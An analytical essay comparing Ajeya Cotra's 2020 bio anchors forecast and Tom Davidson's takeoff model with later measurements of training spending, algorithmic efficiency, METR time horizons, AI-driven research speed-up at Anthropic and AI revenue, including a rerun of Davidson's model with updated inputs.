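
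If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing 2.6-fold a year from GPT-4.5's $400 million, it will reach about $48 billion in early 2030 and pass $100 billion around the end of that year, nine years before Cotra expected. She capped this cost at 1 percent of American GDP, or $233 billion in 2021. If GDP grows 3 percent a year, the largest run will reach the cap in about 2032; on her original schedule, it would do so in the 2040s. If her cap is right, spending can keep growing at its recent rate for only about six more years.

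## Forecast and actual gains in algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's forecast of physical computation for 2025 was close, so nearly all of her error in effective compute comes from her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected the computation needed to train a transformative model to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. Most later estimates of the halving time for language models are less than a year.

### How Cotra chose the rate

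Cotra cautioned that, of the four main components of her model, she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress" (quoted in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*). Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown on image classifiers, programs that recognise what a picture shows. They rebuilt six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the best classifier of 2012. The newest needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, and the requirement halved about every 16 months over the whole period.

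The same paper reported a similar trend for linear programming, a standard method for planning and scheduling. Between 1996 and 2017, the time commercial software took to solve a set of such problems on fixed hardware halved every 13 months. Cotra knew of only one other systematic study, Grace's 2013 survey of six fields. Cotra didn't examine it in detail, but a colleague who knew the results thought they implied halving times of 13 to 36 months.

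Cotra suspected that efficiency would improve more slowly for a transformative model than these trends suggested. Image recognition and linear programming are narrow problems with clear scores that large groups of researchers can work directly on improving. Nobody has trained a transformative model, so the computation needed to train one would have to fall indirectly, through improvements made for other purposes. Halving it might take separate advances in vision, language and movement. She therefore lengthened the halving time, though she saw "massive room for judgment" about how far and expected some readers to shorten it instead.

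She also set limits on how far better algorithms could reduce the compute needed by 2100. The last column of the table shows how soon algorithms would reach each limit if their efficiency tripled every year, a typical later estimate for language models.

| Anchor | Halving time | Gain per year | Largest total gain | Years to reach it at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 1.2 times | 100-fold | 4.2 |
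| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 1.3 times | 100-fold | 4.2 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1.3 times | 1,000-fold | 6.3 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1.4 times | 1,000-fold | 6.3 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 1.4 times | 10,000-fold | 8.4 |
| Evolution | 2 years | 1.4 times | 100,000-fold | 10.5 |

If algorithmic efficiency improved steadily at the rates Cotra forecast, it would take 20 to 33 years to reach the limits she set on total gains. If it improved threefold a year, the short-horizon network would reach its limit for the whole century by the end of 2024. Anyone who corrects the rate therefore also has to decide whether to keep the limits.

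### What researchers measured later

Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), estimated the trend statistically instead of retraining old models. They collected test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted equations that predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from its size, training data and date. To choose among these equations, they checked how well each one predicted results left out of the fit. They estimated that better algorithms lower the loss as much as doubling computation would about every eight months, which makes algorithms 2.8 times as efficient each year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to efficiency growing by a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 each year.

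Alexander's retrospective uses a similar figure from Epoch AI, 3 times a year, and summarises Cotra's assumptions as 1.3 times a year. Over five years the difference compounds:

1.3⁵ ≈ 3.7 and 3⁵ = 243

By 2025, algorithms would thus have been about 65 times more efficient than Cotra expected, a miss of nearly two orders of magnitude.

On a logarithmic scale, about a third of that gap comes from her lengthening the halving time. If she had used the 16-month halving time for image classifiers, she would have forecast a 13-fold gain over five years. The rest comes from the difference between image classifiers and language models, which she could hardly have measured in 2020.

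Marius Hobbhahn, one of Cotra's critics, did only slightly better. His best guess for the halving time, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, was 1.3 to 1.6 years. Alexander credits him with seeing that progress would be faster than Cotra thought, though with two more years of data. But his guess was roughly the image-classifier trend without Cotra's adjustment, and it implies only a 9- to 14-fold gain over five years.

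Estimates from late 2025 vary far more. In December, Epoch AI put the gain at about 6 times a year, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated a different quantity, the fall in the computation needed to catch up with an earlier frontier model, at 16 to 60 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, also from 2025, puts the gain at 2.1 times a year, lower than Ho and colleagues' figure.

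| Estimate | Gain per year | Halving time | Gain over five years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, in Alexander's summary | 1.3 times | 2.6 years | 4-fold |
| Hernandez and Brown, image classifiers | 1.7 times | 16 months | 13-fold |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | 2.1 times | 11 months | 41-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times | 8 months | 180-fold |
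| Epoch AI, December 2025 | 6 times | 5 months | 7,800-fold |
| Catching up with an earlier frontier | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months | 1 million- to 800 million-fold |

### Why the estimates differ

The gains in the last row of the table can't have continued steadily for five years. GPT-3 took a few times 1e23 FLOP to train in 2020. If the requirement had fallen 800 million-fold by 2025, a single chip performing 1e15 FLOP per second could have trained an equally good model in under a second. The catch-up figures may still be right for a year or two after a frontier model appears, when a developer knows what is possible and can train a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model's total excludes the computation used to train the large one.

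Cotra asks when training a transformative model will first become affordable. The catch-up rate is the wrong one for that question, because whoever trains the first such model will have no better model to copy. It is more useful for estimating how soon other developers could follow.

Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the quantity that people measure and forecast tends to overstate what he would call catch-up progress. The fitted trends can also depend heavily on a few models. In one analysis he discussed, EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, was a key data point for the trend in matching Llama 3.1, and he had "no idea what's going on with that model".

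Estimates also differ in how they treat data. Suppose a developer replaces half of a model's training text with carefully chosen exercises, and the model then scores higher on a mathematics test with no change in its design or computation. A study that compares test scores will probably count this as algorithmic progress, while one that measures how well the model predicts ordinary text may find little or none. Ho and colleagues measured prediction and counted only gains in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, so they left out gains from later training.

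Alexander attributes Cotra's error mainly to the difficulty of the task. He writes that progress appears an order of magnitude faster on hard tasks, where much remains to improve, than on easy ones, where researchers have already found the obvious improvements. Matching AlexNet was easy in this sense, and advancing the frontier is hard. Cotra had expected slower progress on a harder and broader task because nobody could optimise for it directly. Experience with language models favours Alexander so far. But if progress on a task slows as researchers exhaust the obvious improvements, it should eventually slow for any fixed level of ability, including the one that would make a model transformative. That is a reason to keep some limit on the total gain, even if Cotra set hers too low.

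The scale of the training run may matter most. Some inventions save a larger share of the computation in large runs than in small ones. For example, a new design might be twice as efficient as the old one in a run of 1e20 FLOP and 20 times as efficient in a run of 1e24 FLOP. If a company adopts this design and then expands its runs from 1e20 to 1e24 FLOP, its advantage over the old design will grow tenfold without any further invention. A researcher who plots efficiency over time will record this growth as steady algorithmic progress.

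*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* uses experiments and extrapolation to estimate how much individual inventions contributed to the trend. It estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold, equivalent to about 11 years of growth at 2.1 times a year. Changes whose benefit depends on scale account for 88 percent of that gain in logarithmic terms. The rest contributed a factor of only about 2.6, or some 9 percent a year. On this account, progress was slower than Cotra assumed for someone who kept training small models and faster for someone at the frontier.

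Cotra's model treats better algorithms and larger training runs as separate trends and multiplies their effects. If most gains in efficiency come from using more computation, the two trends will slow together once companies can no longer multiply their budgets. The 3-times rate would then be a poor guide to the 2030s, even if it describes the past accurately.

### How wrong the 2020 figure was

Cotra's rate was probably too low for language models. Even the low end of Ho and colleagues' interval, 1.8 times a year, is above her fastest assumption of 1.4 times a year. However, her rate applies to a transformative model, and language models are only a stand-in for one, though a much closer one than image classifiers.

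The size of the error is much less certain than Alexander's comparison of 1.3 with 3 suggests. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was about 11 times too low if efficiency improved by a factor of 2.1 a year, and about 2,000 times too low if it improved by a factor of 6, Epoch AI's central estimate. The forecast was too high if the bottom of Epoch AI's range is correct.

The starting date also matters, because the language-model trend begins in 2012, while Cotra's requirements already assumed the algorithms of 2020. Those included transformers, the design behind GPT-3, which date from 2017, so adding their savings over older designs to her forecast would count them twice. If much of the measured gain came from transformers, progress since 2020 may have been slower than the average for the whole period. Also, not every measured gain carries over to her calculation. The Chinchilla result, for example,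 counts as progress in the measurements but raised her estimate of the computation needed for training.

Even so, 1.3 times a year is too low as a best guess for language models. A forecaster with today's evidence would probably choose between 2 and 3 times a year for work at the frontier, with a wide distribution around that estimate instead of the single fixed value that Hobbhahn criticised.

### The gap between algorithms and the brain

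David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Alexander's retrospective, pointed to a different problem with Cotra's starting point. To set her requirements, she needed to know how far the algorithms of 2020 lagged behind the brain. According to the comment, which Alexander reproduced in *Open Thread 422*, she compared human inventions with their natural counterparts and estimated that the algorithms were about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one.

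A dialysis machine uses several hundred times as much energy as a kidney. Solar panels convert light slightly more efficiently than leaves but take about 10,000 times as long to capture as much energy as went into making them. Nvidia's V100 chip performs 10 to 100 times fewer operations per watt than the brain. Schneider-Joseph objected that most of these comparisons have nothing to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have produced much the same result 20 years earlier or later. Alexander had not heard this objection before and asked whether everyone had missed it.

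The objection seems right. Even if algorithmic efficiency grew only 1.3-fold a year, 40 years of progress would reduce the compute needed for training by more than four orders of magnitude, so algorithms can't have been equally far behind the brain in 2000 and 2040. The chip comparison does change over time, since the V100 does at least a thousand times as much computation per watt as a processor from 2000. But this change reflects progress in hardware, and Cotra needed a measure of algorithms.

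Cotra's adjustment is smaller than the one in the comment, because her central model uses 1e16 FLOP per second, a net increase of only one order of magnitude over the brain. She called the adjustment modest and said it reflected how sophisticated the architectures of 2020 seemed. The adjustment affects the three neural-network anchors and the genome anchor, which together have 75 percent of the weight, but not the lifetime or evolution anchors.

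Schneider-Joseph's argument does not show whether Cotra's starting level was too high or too low. If the algorithms of 2020 were closer to the brain's efficiency than she assumed, her requirement was too high, which adds to the error in the rate. If they were further behind, the two errors partly cancel. Under her formula, a model ten times larger takes about 63 times as much computation to train. For the neural-network anchors, a starting model of 1e17 FLOP per second would therefore have offset the 65-fold miss in algorithms almost exactly in 2025, and that size is within the one order of magnitude she allowed for error. But the error in the rate keeps growing, so a fixed error in the starting level cannot keep offsetting it. If the rates of 1.3 and 3 times a year both continued to 2030, the miss would be about 4,300-fold, and the starting model would have to be 100 times larger than she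 assumed to cancel it.

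## Forecast and actual capabilities and economic effects

Cotra's model estimates only how likely a training run of a given size is to produce a transformative model, so even a perfect forecast of computation and algorithms would not have let her predict what AI systems could do in 2026. Grok 4's training run used 5e26 FLOP, about 20,000 times less than the median of her short-horizon anchor, before adjusting for better algorithms. A reader of her report could infer that such a model would probably not transform the economy, but not whether it could repair a program or book a flight.

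In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) also skipped the intermediate stages. He asked what would happen to the economy if AI could replace human workers, and relied mostly on other reports for estimates of when that would happen. Only a few of Cotra's and Davidson's statements can be compared with events so far.

| Forecaster and date | Statement | Record by November 2026 |
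|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Training a model to learn new skills that take people hours or days will be expensive | Unsettled |
| Davidson, 2021 | Economic data suggest no growth above 30 percent a year for about 20 years | True for the first five years |
| Davidson, 2021 | Fast growth in machine learning might be an early sign of such growth | AI companies have grown very fast, but the world economy has not sped up |
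| Cotra, 2022 | Surprisingly few companies make money from language models | Out of date |

### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), a METR paper, proposed the best-known measure of what AI systems can do, after all of the reports were written. This measure, the 50 percent time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human.

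METR hires experienced programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and the researchers fit a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 16 hours and b is 1, for example, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a four-hour task. Its chance reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about ten minutes or less.

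METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that a model's time horizon refers to how long tasks take human experts, not how long the model works on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks near its horizon, rather than being even on each one. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The experts who set the times were new to the projects, so a regular employee might need much less time for the same work.

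In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Estimating the task length at which a model succeeds half the time requires enough tasks that the model usually fails. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest ones, and a few faulty tasks can change it a lot.

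*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. A 40-hour horizon would be about 17 times GPT-5's, though the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

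For the update, METR also tested the models' judgement, and they did much worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work. He writes that OpenAI's horizon at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Those data are self-reported, and Anthropic has not released comparable figures. METR already accepts much of his criticism. It describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between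 kinds of work. METR's trend is therefore good evidence that AI is improving rapidly at software tasks that a computer can check, but a poor guide to how much of a job AI can take over.

### The two meanings of horizon

Cotra's effective horizon length and METR's time horizon are both measured in units of time, but they describe different things.

| | Cotra's effective horizon length | METR time horizon |
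|---|---|---|
| What it describes | How a model is trained | What a trained model can do |
| Whose time | The model's, until it learns whether it did well | A skilled person's, to complete the task |
| Effect of a higher value | Training costs more | The model is more capable |
| Where the number comes from | An assumption, from one second to several years | Tests, mostly on software tasks |

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander rejects Cotra's anchor with a horizon of seconds. He also calls a horizon of years unlikely, because most human projects take less than a year or split into parts that do. He cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI needs a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it can seriously improve itself. If that guess is right, he concludes, Cotra's anchors of seconds, hours and years were all wrong by at least an order of magnitude.

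His argument confuses the two horizons. To refute Cotra's short-horizon anchor, someone would have to train a model as large as the anchor assumes, with feedback as quick, and find that it wasn't transformative. If algorithms improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 1.2e29 FLOP at 2020 efficiency, or about 1/80 of the anchor's median. The anchor covers a wide range, so the limits of today's models count against its low end but don't rule out the anchor.

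METR's results may even support short horizons. Suppose a developer trains a model on one-hour programming problems, each graded by automatic tests at the end, and the model can then complete a 40-hour project. Its METR horizon would be 40 times the delay in its feedback, so a model could learn to do long tasks without training on equally long ones. Outsiders can't easily tell how well this describes real systems, because companies rarely disclose how they train them.

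The weak results on judgement favour longer horizons. Developers can easily train a model on problems whose answers a computer can check, but, as Newsroom America notes, this kind of training is harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Cotra meant her longer horizons to capture this difficulty. If models keep getting better at code but not at such choices, a transformative model may need the slow and expensive feedback she worried about in 2020.

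In 2022 she thought her prediction about learning had come true so far, but neither kind of horizon shows whether it has. METR's tasks mostly test skills that a model acquired in training, so even success on a week-long task is weak evidence of how efficiently the model could learn an unfamiliar skill.

Cotra had also said she would be surprised if a model did well on language tasks after training on only as many words as a person sees in a lifetime. Even if a person sees a billion words in a lifetime, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trained on roughly 15,000 times as much text. But developers have little reason to use less text than they can get, so the amount they use doesn't show how little would be enough.

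### AI in AI research

Cotra's 2022 standard for transformative AI was a model that could automate most machine-learning research and engineering, enough to make progress many times faster. The most detailed outside evidence on such automation comes from METR, which examined internal data and interviewed staff at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026.

After October 2025, Anthropic's models improved 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This figure is based on Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the overall pace at about double the earlier one, and METR thought the true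 figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 percent of it to AI, again with a lot of uncertainty. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase. Anthropic's researchers mostly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

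Anthropic's employees reported far larger gains in informal polls in October, saying its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and individual gains are not the same as the company's overall gain. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey, citing the survey's sample size and framing, and earlier METR research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

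Bottlenecks can explain much of the difference between the two figures. If a researcher spends half the day coding and AI makes that part ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) ≈ 1.8

Even instant coding would only double the researcher's speed. Kwa, lead author on METR's time-horizon paper, discusses the case in which other work is a strict bottleneck that also limits how much extra code is worth writing. He presents his model as a personal opinion, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

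The evidence that the pace of research has permanently doubled is weak. The faster period has lasted only a year, and METR noted that progress may have been unusually slow in the years before it. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no lasting change in the rate. The acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included, and outsiders can't test those.

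Anthropic's recent estimates were also below a doubling, at 1.5 times or more in the document released with Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.7 times in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR says its figure is higher than the Haiku 5.5 estimate because it had data on newer models. Greenblatt, whose dates Cotra had compared with her own, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result suggested faster progress than he and METR's team had expected.

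Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

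### Revenue and economic growth

AI revenue has grown rapidly since 2022, when language models made less money than Cotra expected. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, or fifteenfold over the two years. In the part of 2026 before he wrote, it had been growing at a rate of eightfold a year.

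Part of this acceleration comes from faster-growing companies making up a larger share of revenue. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten. Suppose one company has 90 percent of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another has 10 percent and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

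Revenue is also weak evidence of whether customers produce more. A firm can pay for AI and gain nothing from it, or gain far more than it pays if competition keeps prices low.

Davidson considered the objection that the economy should show signs of explosive growth before it arrives. The economist William Nordhaus looked for such signs in 2021 and didn't find them. Davidson agreed that this was a reason to doubt that growth would pass 30 percent within a couple of decades, but thought it was weak evidence about later years.

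In the growth models he studied, if AI lets machines and software do the work of people, a larger share of income goes to the owners of capital, who can invest it in more machines and earn still more to invest. If the models are right, capital's share should rise, and automation should spread through many kinds of work at an increasing pace.

Part of the objection was that no sector was growing explosively. AI companies now are, but new industries often grow quickly while they are small. The world economy, at about $120 trillion, would have to add $36 trillion to grow by 30 percent in a year. A hypothetical AI industry with $100 billion in revenue that grew eightfold in a year would add $0.7 trillion, or 0.6 percent of the world economy, even if none of that money came out of other spending. After two more such years, its revenue would exceed $50 trillion. Either its growth would slow sharply,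 or its effect on the world economy would soon be obvious.

World growth is still a few percent a year, as economists expected. In a survey Davidson cites, every expert gave a 90 percent chance that growth in income per person would average less than 5 percent a year until 2100. Davidson put the probability of explosive growth this century at more than 10 percent. He based this on a chance of over 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and a chance of over one in three that it then causes explosive growth. The progress since 2021 is mainly evidence about the first of these probabilities. If that rose to 90 percent and the second stayed at one in three, his estimate would be 30 percent.

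### Whether 2026 systems meet the thresholds

| Threshold | Situation in November 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI, with world growth of 20 to 30 percent a year | Growth of a few percent | No |
| Davidson's explosive growth, above 30 percent a year | Growth of a few percent | No |
| Cotra's 2022 standard, with most AI research automated and progress many times faster | Progress about twice as fast at Anthropic, with people in charge | No |
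| Cotra's January 2026 definition of fully automated AI research | Researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant | No |

The third threshold is the hardest to judge. Cotra's 2022 example was a tenfold speed-up, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is about twofold. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to accelerate at least 90 percent of the work, including choosing which directions to pursue, which models still do badly.

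After reading her METR colleagues' findings, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy (quoted by thezvi). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July were already past an early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. A company can cross such thresholds well before AI does most of its research.

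AI could soon be capable of serious self-improvement. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in this finding. If the time horizon is one work week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month of work in about eight months and three months of work in a little over a year. The AI Futures team guessed that serious self-improvement would need a horizon of roughly one to three months, but Alexander cautions that horizons on METR's chart may not carry over to real work.

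Davidson thought explosive growth would require AI to speed up automation across a very wide range of tasks, in producing goods and services as well as in research. Faster AI research alone would not be enough to reach the growth thresholds. In one model he discusses, automating a fixed set of tasks raises growth only temporarily. Regulation, the need for physical experiments or the supply of materials could also hold growth back. Davidson thought there was a less than 50 percent chance that such a bottleneck would prevent 30 percent growth, but said he had spent very little time on the question.

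## Rerunning the timeline models with measured inputs

In 2025 John Crox took Davidson's successor to Cotra's model, replaced some of its assumptions with newer estimates, and ran it again. The predicted date by which AI could do all economic work moved from about 2040 to late 2028. Alexander cites the rerun in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* as evidence that Cotra's method was sound and that one wrong number made her forecast wrong. The rerun only partly supports this, because at least half of the change comes from an input that Crox had to guess.

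### Davidson's model

Davidson's model, which Open Philanthropy published in January 2023, keeps the structure of Cotra's but forecasts AI that can do all cognitive work. Davidson took the training compute requirement from Cotra's anchors and raised it tenfold because his target was more demanding. His best guess was 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

Cotra assumed that algorithms and hardware improve at steady rates. Davidson made these rates depend on the money and labour going into research, and he let AI do part of that research before it could do all of it. He guessed that AI able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, would need 10,000 times less effective compute than AI able to do them all. In his model, the weaker systems therefore arrive years earlier and help build the stronger ones.

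To estimate how much they help, Davidson borrowed a standard economic model of automation. If AI takes over half the tasks in a field, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. Running many more copies of the AI raises output further, but the tasks that only people can do hold it back. If AI automates a share x of the tasks, output grows by a factor of between:

1 / (1 − x) and 1 / (1 − x)³

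Automating half the tasks multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating a fifth of them multiplies it by about 1.25 to 2. Davidson applied the same reasoning to research. He also expected investment to grow much faster once AI could automate about 6 percent of economic tasks and investors "woke up" to its potential.

| Training requirement with 2020 algorithms | Date in Cotra's framework | Date in Davidson's model |
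|---|---|---|
| 1e33 FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 1e36 FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| 1e39 FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to AI's help and two to faster growth in spending, while other changes moved the date later. The difference is largest for the highest requirement, where he also assumed the widest gap between partial and full automation, so weaker systems have longer to help. This made late dates seem less likely to him. He reasoned that full automation would take until 2060 only if nobody built AI before 2040 that was good enough to bring it about within the following couple of decades, and developers might reach that lower bar much sooner.

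Published accounts give several dates for the model. The 2044 in the table comes from a single run with Davidson's best guesses. The often-quoted 2043 is the median of 10,000 runs with inputs drawn at random from his ranges. The comparable median for Cotra's framework is 2053, so the shift is ten years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a page that accompanies the interactive version, gives a median of 2045, presumably from a different set of runs. Crox's starting date of about 2040 also comes from a single run. Davidson estimated that letting AI think for longer, as a substitute for a larger training run, would bring his best guess forward by about five years, so Crox's version probably included that option. All these dates are for what AI could do, and companies might take years longer to put it to work.

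Some readers thought the dates were too early. Trent Kannegieter wrote a review with five arguments for later dates, and Davidson encouraged him to publish it.

### The 2025 rerun

Crox changed how fast the inputs grow and how much AI could already automate.

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of current automation | 2032 |
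| Both | Late 2028 |

The growth rates come from Epoch AI's measurements at the time, which showed the physical computation in the largest training runs growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Crox put the growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original. Davidson's model doesn't let users set the rate of algorithmic progress directly, only the growth in the researchers and computers working on it, and it assumes that each doubling of those inputs multiplies efficiency by 2^1.25. Crox therefore made the inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, which makes algorithms about three times as efficient each year (2.4^1.25 ≈ 3).

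The estimate of current automation is much less certain. Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. He inferred both models' sizes from their prices and put their effective compute at up to 1e27 FLOP. In Davidson's model, going from 1 to 100 percent automation takes about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. If systems at 1e27 FLOP already automate a little more than 1 percent of tasks, full automation requires somewhat less than 1e33 FLOP. Crox arrived at 2e32 FLOP, which is 5,000 times less than Davidson's requirement.

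Crox had some evidence for the 2.5 percent. In METR's tests on research engineering, the best models of late 2024 scored as well as human researchers working for about four hours. Researchers whom Epoch AI interviewed expected programming to drive early automation, though they disagreed about when it would matter. Neither source gives a percentage, and Crox conceded that the number was hard to ground in evidence. He considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible. As a rough check, he calculated that automating 1 percent of the work would make AI tools worth about $500 a month to a researcher earning $500,000 a year, which seemed low if anything.

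Fast growth in effective compute makes the forecast less sensitive to this guess. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by 11 months, compared with two and a half years at the original 2.5-fold growth.

For the same reason, how much each change contributes depends on which is applied first. Epoch AI's growth rates move the original date five to six years earlier, but only three to four if the model already uses Crox's lower requirement. The measurements therefore account for between 30 and 50 percent of the total change.

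Crox's overall estimate was 2030, later than the model's estimate of late 2028. He switched from the interactive model to a spreadsheet, where he worked out three scenarios and manually added the speed-up from AI shortly before full automation.

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that 2024 systems could automate | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Effective compute needed to go from 1 to 100 percent | 4.5 orders of magnitude | 6 | 8 |
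| Growth in computation and algorithms | No slowdown | Modest slowdown | Severe slowdown |
| Full automation | 2026 | 2027 or 2028 | 2035 |

He gave the mean as 2030, close to the simple average of the three dates. He chose the scenarios himself, so this mean doesn't come from a probability distribution, unlike the results of Davidson's 10,000 runs.

Events through late 2026 have been closest to the central scenario. Crox expected the revenue of leading AI companies to grow 3- to 10-fold in 2025 in that scenario and about 10-fold in the aggressive one. Actual revenue grew 4.7-fold. The aggressive scenario also has AI doing all research by the end of 2026, but Anthropic's researchers were still using it mainly as an assistant at that point.

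The central scenario looks too slow in one respect. Crox expected AI to be capable of at least 20 percent of AI research tasks by the end of 2026 while barely speeding up progress, but METR estimated that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. Davidson guessed in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, his 2023 summary of the model, that automating 40 percent of AI research would make it about 1.8 times as fast. By that estimate, Anthropic would have automated around 40 percent of its AI research. This is weak evidence, since METR's estimate covers one company and could be far off.

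Crox also accepted that data centres would probably cost more than the $10 billion he had assumed for 2027. His figure could still be right for a single training run, which may use only about 5 percent of a company's compute budget. But he admitted that in that case the model can't show that the whole programme is affordable.

### From growth rates to dates

A gap of ten orders of magnitude shows why growth rates matter so much. It is a little smaller than the distance from GPT-3's training run to the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. The time needed to cross it is:

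years = 10 / log₁₀(growth per year)

By Alexander's figures, crossing takes 18 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth Cotra and Davidson expected, and 9.7 years at the 10.7-fold annual growth Epoch AI measured.

Crox gives 2.5 for the original rate, at which crossing would take 25 years. Crox's 2.5 and Alexander's 3.6 can both be right, because the growth rate in Davidson's model changes over time. Once investors recognize AI's potential, human investment alone raises effective compute about fivefold a year. The rate falls to about 2.5-fold when the largest training run can no longer use a bigger share of the world's chips. Crox's number comes from the interactive model's original settings, and Alexander's could be an average over faster and slower periods. Alexander's could also be a mistake, because he gives the same number as Epoch AI's growth rate for physical computation alone. The measured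 rates of 10.7 and 12 differ only because Crox assumed slightly faster growth in physical computation.

### Testing the one-parameter explanation

Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to today's expectations. The table applies this correction to the gap of ten orders of magnitude, with algorithmic progress set to threefold a year in both columns. The first column uses Alexander's starting rate for physical computation, 3.6, and the second uses Crox's, 4.

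| Correction | Years to cross, starting from 3.6 times a year | Years to cross, starting from 2.5 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 25 |
| Algorithms only | 11 | 13 |
| Physical computation only | 15 | 14 |
| Both | 10 | 9 |

With Alexander's numbers, he is right: fixing algorithms saves seven of the eight years. With Crox's, fixing physical computation alone helps almost as much.

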